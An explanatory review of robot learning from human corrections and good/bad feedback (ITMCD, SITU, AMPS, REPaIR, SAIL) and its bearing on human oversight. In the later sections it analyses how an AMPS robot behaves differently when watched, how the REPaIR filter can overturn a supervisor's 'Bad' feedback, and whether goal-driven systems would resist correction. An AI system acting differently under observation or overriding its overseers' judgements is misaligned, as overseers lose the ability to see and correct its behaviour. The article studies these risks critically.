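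The paper's headline claim of a tenfold saving rests on a looser comparison. The robot succeeded in 78.3% of trials after 5 hours of data, while an earlier system from another group had reached 75% after about 89 hours. The two systems used different networks and different robots, so the saving cannot be due to corrections alone. The twofold figure is better evidence, though of the three real tasks it covers only the shirt, because recording enough full demonstrations for the others was impractical. It also leaves out some of the teacher's time, because when the robot completed a run without help, Hu and colleagues added the run to the training data but did not count it toward the human budget, even though someone had to be ready to step in.

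Two papers from 2026 report similar results. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, let the robot decide when to hand over control by comparing its camera views and planned movements with those from successful runs. In tests on real two-armed tasks, targeted corrections improved the robot with substantially less operator-control time than additional full demonstrations. The robot also ended up more successful than when the operator decided when to take over. Across four tasks, *RoboPocket* (2026) reports up to twice the data efficiency of adding demonstrations alone, using corrections that people recorded without running the robot.

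Corrections alone may not be enough. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. It learns from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts, which people label as successes or failures. On the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with training on demonstrations alone. The experiment does not isolate the effect of corrections, and Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone could have produced these gains. They argue that taking over interrupts the robot, and that even experts correct it inconsistently and cannot easily teach it subtler things such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes.

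Unlike ITMCD and SITU, this robot has success labels, which measure whether the task went well. But the training still marks every human correction as a good action, whatever happened next. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, and there is now evidence that they often don't. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were used to operating robots by remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The person's action was better than the one the robot would have taken in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case. Relative to the shortest way of doing the task, every participant was also less efficient when intervening than when giving a full demonstration. Recovering from a robot's mistake partway through a task is presumably harder than starting from the beginning.

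The timing of a correction affects what the robot learns from it. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares robots trained on corrections made before an error with robots trained on corrections made after one. Over ten successful runs in each of 12 settings, the robots corrected afterwards made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for those corrected beforehand. The robots corrected afterwards had apparently learned to recover from mistakes they had not made. In *RaC*, by contrast, Hu and colleagues taught recovery on purpose, and robots that backed up and tried again more often also succeeded more often, but their successful runs in simulation took longer than those of robots trained on full demonstrations.

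## What the work suggests about human oversight of robots in use

An engineer who programs a household robot cannot foresee every kitchen it will work in. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the people who live or work with a robot should be able to change its task after deployment. In the SITU paper, Gutierrez, Niekum, Short and Thomaz add that even people who have never taught a robot before should be able to make these changes as each failure happens.

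Both papers present correction as a way to make robots more useful. Neither discusses AI safety or human oversight. Oversight here means people's ability to notice that a deployed system is doing the wrong thing, stop it and change what it does next. Any lesson about oversight is therefore an inference from the work.

### A robot that calls for help

ITMCD was one part of a joint project between UT Austin and Georgia Tech, which Niekum and colleagues describe in their slides on remote operators. The idea was to put robots to work before they are fully capable, accept that they will run into problems, and let a remote supervisor's feedback improve them. The example is a hotel robot that sets out and clears away a catered breakfast. It arrives able to recognise plates and coffee pots, open doors, pour water and move around safely, and it has a formal description of tasks such as serving coffee.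 When something goes wrong, the plan is as follows:

1. The robot classifies the outcome of what it has just done. This should cover more than broken hardware or an arm that has strayed from its path. After cooking a pancake, for instance, the robot should be able to tell whether it is undercooked, browned, burnt or stuck to the pan.
2. If the outcome calls for a new plan, the robot tries to make one.
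3. If replanning fails, the robot contacts a call centre.
4. It tells the operator what it perceives, which goal it was pursuing and which part failed. Earlier research had found that operators respond significantly faster if they also see the robot's last 5 to 10 seconds of activity.
5. The operator corrects the task, and the robot learns from the correction.

The operator gets involved at step 3, after the software has detected a problem and failed to solve it. This saves the operator time, but the operator never hears about failures the software doesn't detect. If the software mistakes a burnt pancake for a browned one, it doesn't call the operator, and a guest gets the burnt pancake.

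The researchers worked on several parts of this plan separately. One was choosing the camera angle from which a robot can best see that it has failed. For another, Yuchen Cui and Niekum developed a method in which the robot proposes a path and a person marks its good and bad parts. The robot picks the path whose marking should be most informative about what the person wants. In simulated grid worlds, this method got closer to the desired behaviour than two alternatives with the same amount of labelling.

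ITMCD suits the plan less well than the slides suggest. In the pouring experiment, people corrected Poli by moving its arm, which someone in a call centre cannot do. The project planned to use RobotsFor.Me, a web interface that lets a remote person see the robot's surroundings, control it and teach it. Corrections made that way might be less consistent than those made by hand, and ITMCD performs poorly when corrections are inconsistent.

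### How far correction amounts to oversight

ITMCD and SITU use an explicit task model, which would be valuable to an overseer. A person can compare the graph before and after a correction and see, for example, that the robot now removes the lid before it reaches for the pitcher. The graph can also expose mistakes. All twelve wrong updates in the pouring test contained loops, so someone who looked at the graphs could have rejected them before the robot moved. The neural networks that run many newer robots have no such graph to inspect.

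But the graph shows only part of what has changed. If ITMCD widens the conditions under which pouring may start, the robot will behave differently even though the graph looks the same. The nodes are also labeled with numbers, so someone has to work out what each one does.

A correction also lasts. After an operator steers a stuck robot through a doorway, the robot may need help again the next day. A correction that becomes part of the task can prevent that, but it can also make the operator's mistake permanent.

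One argument against treating correction as oversight is that someone has to notice the failure. A robot that pours last week's milk completes every step of its task, and nothing in the graph marks the result as wrong. Even when someone is watching, the absence of a correction is hard to interpret. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines whether how competent a robot is and how easy its movements are to read affect when people correct it and which corrections they see as necessary. If they do, the absence of a correction means different things with different robots.

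ITMCD and SITU also treat every correction as right, whoever gives it. This may be harmless in a private kitchen, but a hotel guest who can move the robot's arm could change how it serves breakfast to everyone else. An operator would therefore need some control over who may teach it.

A robot can incorporate even a good correction incorrectly, as happened at least in part in 21 of ITMCD's 25 updates. A person who has just shown the robot what to do may reasonably assume that it has learned the lesson. It would be safer to test the robot with a closed pitcher and an open one before leaving it alone, and to keep the old graph in case either test fails. Neither algorithm includes such a step.

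ITMCD and SITU also don't maximize a reward that a correction could reduce, so these robots have no incentive to avoid correction. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a system that did pursue a goal would accept a correction that interfered with it, a central worry in AI safety research. None of the lab's papers discussed here addresses AI alignment, and a search found no public statement by Thomaz on alignment or oversight as such.

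### When nobody is watching

Thomaz's lab has studied the human side of this problem more directly. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) describes two difficulties, people's short attention spans and their misunderstanding of tasks. The studies behind it use reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and add feedback from a person who presses "Good" or "Bad" after an action. Unlike someone giving a corrective demonstration, this person judges what the robot did without showing it what to do instead.

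Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, considered a robot that is learning to put away cups and may still be trying out faster ways after finding a reliable one. If it experiments while the owner is out of the room, it may leave broken glass in the kitchen. Their algorithm, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), lets the robot experiment while someone is watching and otherwise limits it to approved actions.

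AMPS builds on policy shaping, an earlier method that turns button presses into probabilities. Let Δ be the number of times people have called an action good in a given state, minus the number of times they have called it bad. Let C be the assumed chance that any one press is correct. The probability that the action is good is then

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The researchers set C to 0.9. One "Good" gives an action a probability of 90%, two give it almost 99%, and a single "Bad" gives it 10%. The robot multiplies this by the probability it would give the action from its rewards alone, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

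AMPS changes which actions the robot considers. When someone is watching, the robot chooses at random between two groups, actions the person has not yet seen in this state and actions that have received more "Good" than "Bad" feedback. When nobody is watching, it considers only the second group.

In the first test, a simulated robot had to push a cup to a spot on the edge of a table without knocking it off. A simulated teacher watched 20 of the 100 episodes, in two sessions of ten. Over the whole run, AMPS collected 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and to 6% when the teacher watched throughout, as expected of a method designed for absent teachers.

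The test with people was less conclusive. Fourteen came to the lab, and the analysis covers ten. Each gave Poli feedback for ten episodes, sat behind a curtain for five, came back for four and left it alone for the last one. Over those twenty episodes, the two methods performed about equally (p = 0.79). The researchers then continued each robot's learning in simulation up to episode 150. AMPS collected about 14% more reward there, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.085).

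The design is more interesting for oversight than the result. It is based on the assumption that human attention is scarce, so the robot saves risky behaviour for when someone can step in. However, this protection covers only states in which somebody has approved an action. In any other state the robot returns to ordinary policy shaping and may try something new with nobody in the room. The robot also explores more when someone is watching, so an observer gets an unrepresentative view of its behaviour. This is safer than the reverse, but anyone who wanted to know how the robot behaves unattended would have to check recordings.

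### Letting the robot ask

With AMPS, people decide when to watch the robot. Gutierrez joined the team for the follow-up, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019). There, the robot itself asked for attention whenever it reached a state in which no action had more "Good" than "Bad" presses, unless it had asked too recently.

Twelve people taught a robot to sort four cups by colour while copying out lists of words by hand, which stood in for a supervisor's other work. Each person tried three arrangements, in varying order, and the robot took twelve actions in each.

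| Who decided when the person should watch | Actions that received feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The person (AMPS) | 5.8 | 77 |
| The robot, at fixed intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, when it had no approved action (Active AMPS) | 3.0 | 136 |

Compared with AMPS, the robot that asked when it had no approved action received 48.5% less feedback, and people copied 77.5% more words. When the researchers continued the learning in simulation, all three arrangements performed almost identically, which they attributed to the short time people spent with the robot.

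Most of the saving came from no longer making people decide when to attend to the robot. Calling them at fixed intervals gained about 43 of the 60 extra words, and choosing the moments better gained the rest. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues conclude that people who chose for themselves spent more time with the robot than it needed. The extra time did not measurably improve the robot's learning, but it may still be useful if supervision is also meant to catch mistakes that the robot would never ask about.

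The rule for asking identifies states that lack approval but not states that were approved by mistake. One net "Good" stops the robot from asking about a state again unless a later "Bad" cancels it, so one careless click can end the questions about that state. In the training run the researchers used to prepare the study, the robot stopped asking altogether at action 73.

When the researchers asked for suggestions, five of the twelve participants wanted to say more than "Good" or "Bad". One wanted to "help the robot know where to go", which is close to what a corrective demonstration does.

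### When the teacher is wrong

The next study, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), dealt with mistaken approval. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz started from the observation that people tend to be wrong in particular situations. For example, a teacher who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend may give good advice in the middle of the table and bad advice near the limits of its reach.

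Their filter, REPaIR, compares each piece of feedback with how well things turned out. For every action that received feedback, it finds the best total reward from any episode that included that action and feedback, R_best. It then places this between the lowest and highest such totals on record:

trust in a "Good" = (R_best − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

Trust in a "Bad" is 1 minus the same fraction. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, discards feedback in the middle and reverses feedback with very low trust. If the totals range from −110 to 90 and someone called an action bad in an episode that totaled 85, the fraction is 0.975 and trust in the "Bad" is only 0.025. With the thresholds the researchers used for policy shaping in simulation, REPaIR would change that "Bad" to a "Good".

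They added REPaIR to three learning methods and tested each at six levels of feedback accuracy, from correct feedback in no states to correct feedback in all of them. Each method has a setting for how much to trust the teacher, and they compared REPaIR with ten values of that setting. For policy shaping, REPaIR matched or beat most of these values at all six levels. For the other two methods, it did so at every level except perfect feedback, where overruling the teacher can only make the robot perform worse.

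In a test on a real robot, feedback came from a camera system instead of human teachers. The system lost sight of a cup whenever the arm blocked its view. REPaIR had the highest average over five runs, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

In a later study with human participants, *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2023) introduced another filter, which judges feedback by whether the robot's rewards improve as expected. It raised the share of correct human feedback from 57.5% to 65%. About one judgement in three was still wrong, and the starting figure was not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The volunteers in the cup-pushing study did much better, with feedback that closely matched the simulated teacher's. People's reliability as supervisors evidently depends a great deal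 on what they are supervising.

Both filters need a reward to compare the feedback with, and REPaIR needs that reward to be correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state this requirement, citing work by the AI safety researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. They say that a robot with an imperfect teacher and no other information cannot tell what people want. ITMCD and SITU have no reward, so neither filter could screen their corrections unless one were added.

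The assumption is also awkward for oversight, because people are most needed as overseers when the programmed goal is wrong. In that case, a robot with a filter like REPaIR might score well on the wrong goal, receive a "Bad" from someone who can see the problem, and reverse that feedback. The filter suits experiments like these, where the teacher is less reliable than the reward, but it would be a poor choice when the person is there to catch errors in the reward.

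### Supervision by passers-by

The participants in these studies had agreed to teach a robot. In *SAIL* (2019), by contrast, Short, Allevato and Thomaz put a robot in a university atrium, with no handler or written instructions, to see what help passersby would give it. They ruled out hands-on demonstrations by strangers as potentially unsafe. The same concern would rule out ITMCD's hands-on corrections in such a place.

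The robot repeatedly picked up a yellow block and put it in a red bowl, then picked up the bowl and tipped the block out. An expert had taught it each skill with a single keyframe demonstration. Before the robot went to the atrium, software made 40 altered versions of each skill and tried them in simulation. It kept the ten that best balanced moving differently from the original with leaving the objects in nearly the same place. In the atrium, the robot asked people to judge each step by pressing a tick or a cross on a touchscreen. It also recorded sounds, images and the effort in its joints so it could learn to recognise success and failure when nobody was there.

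Over six sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, the robot carried out 496 actions and received labels for 163 of them, about a third, or roughly one label every two minutes. In the two pilot sessions, most people left after one or two steps, at most about a quarter of a task. The researchers then changed the software so that the robot would ask about something useful as soon as anyone appeared, but most visitors still stayed for only a few steps.

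Passers-by called 95 actions successes and 68 failures, a success rate of 58%. When an expert labelled the robot's movements in the lab, the rate was 95%. The robot may have done worse in the atrium, or strangers may have judged it more harshly. No expert labelled the atrium actions, so the results cannot distinguish these explanations.

Short and colleagues also noticed that people often gave feedback until the robot failed a step or ran into a planning error, and then some or all of them left. A "failure" label is useful, but people often left just when they might have helped the robot recover. Some visitors moved the objects out of the robot's reach or tried to put them in its gripper.

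The experimenters had to step in ten times, about once every 32 minutes. Seven times they retrieved objects that the robot had pushed or poured off the table or out of reach. Once, someone walked away without answering and the control program froze. The freeze hardly mattered when the robot was handling a block and a bowl, but it shows that a robot can depend heavily on a person who has no obligation to stay. Passers-by supplied useful training data, but somebody responsible for the robot still had to be nearby.

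### Robots in hospitals

A hospital has staff on duty, but they have patients to look after. Thomaz and Chu founded Diligent Robotics, which Serve Robotics has owned since January 2026. The company makes Moxi, a robot that carries supplies around hospitals. None of the studies described here tested Moxi or linked it to ITMCD or SITU, so their results are not evidence about how it behaves when it gets stuck or how its remote staff respond.

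The work suggests that a hospital should ask whether a robot with remote support learns from the help it receives. If its software stays the same after an operator frees it, a mistake by the operator affects only that incident, though the same problem may come back the next day. If the robot does learn, the hospital also needs to know who checks what it has learned, and whether that happens before the change reaches other robots.
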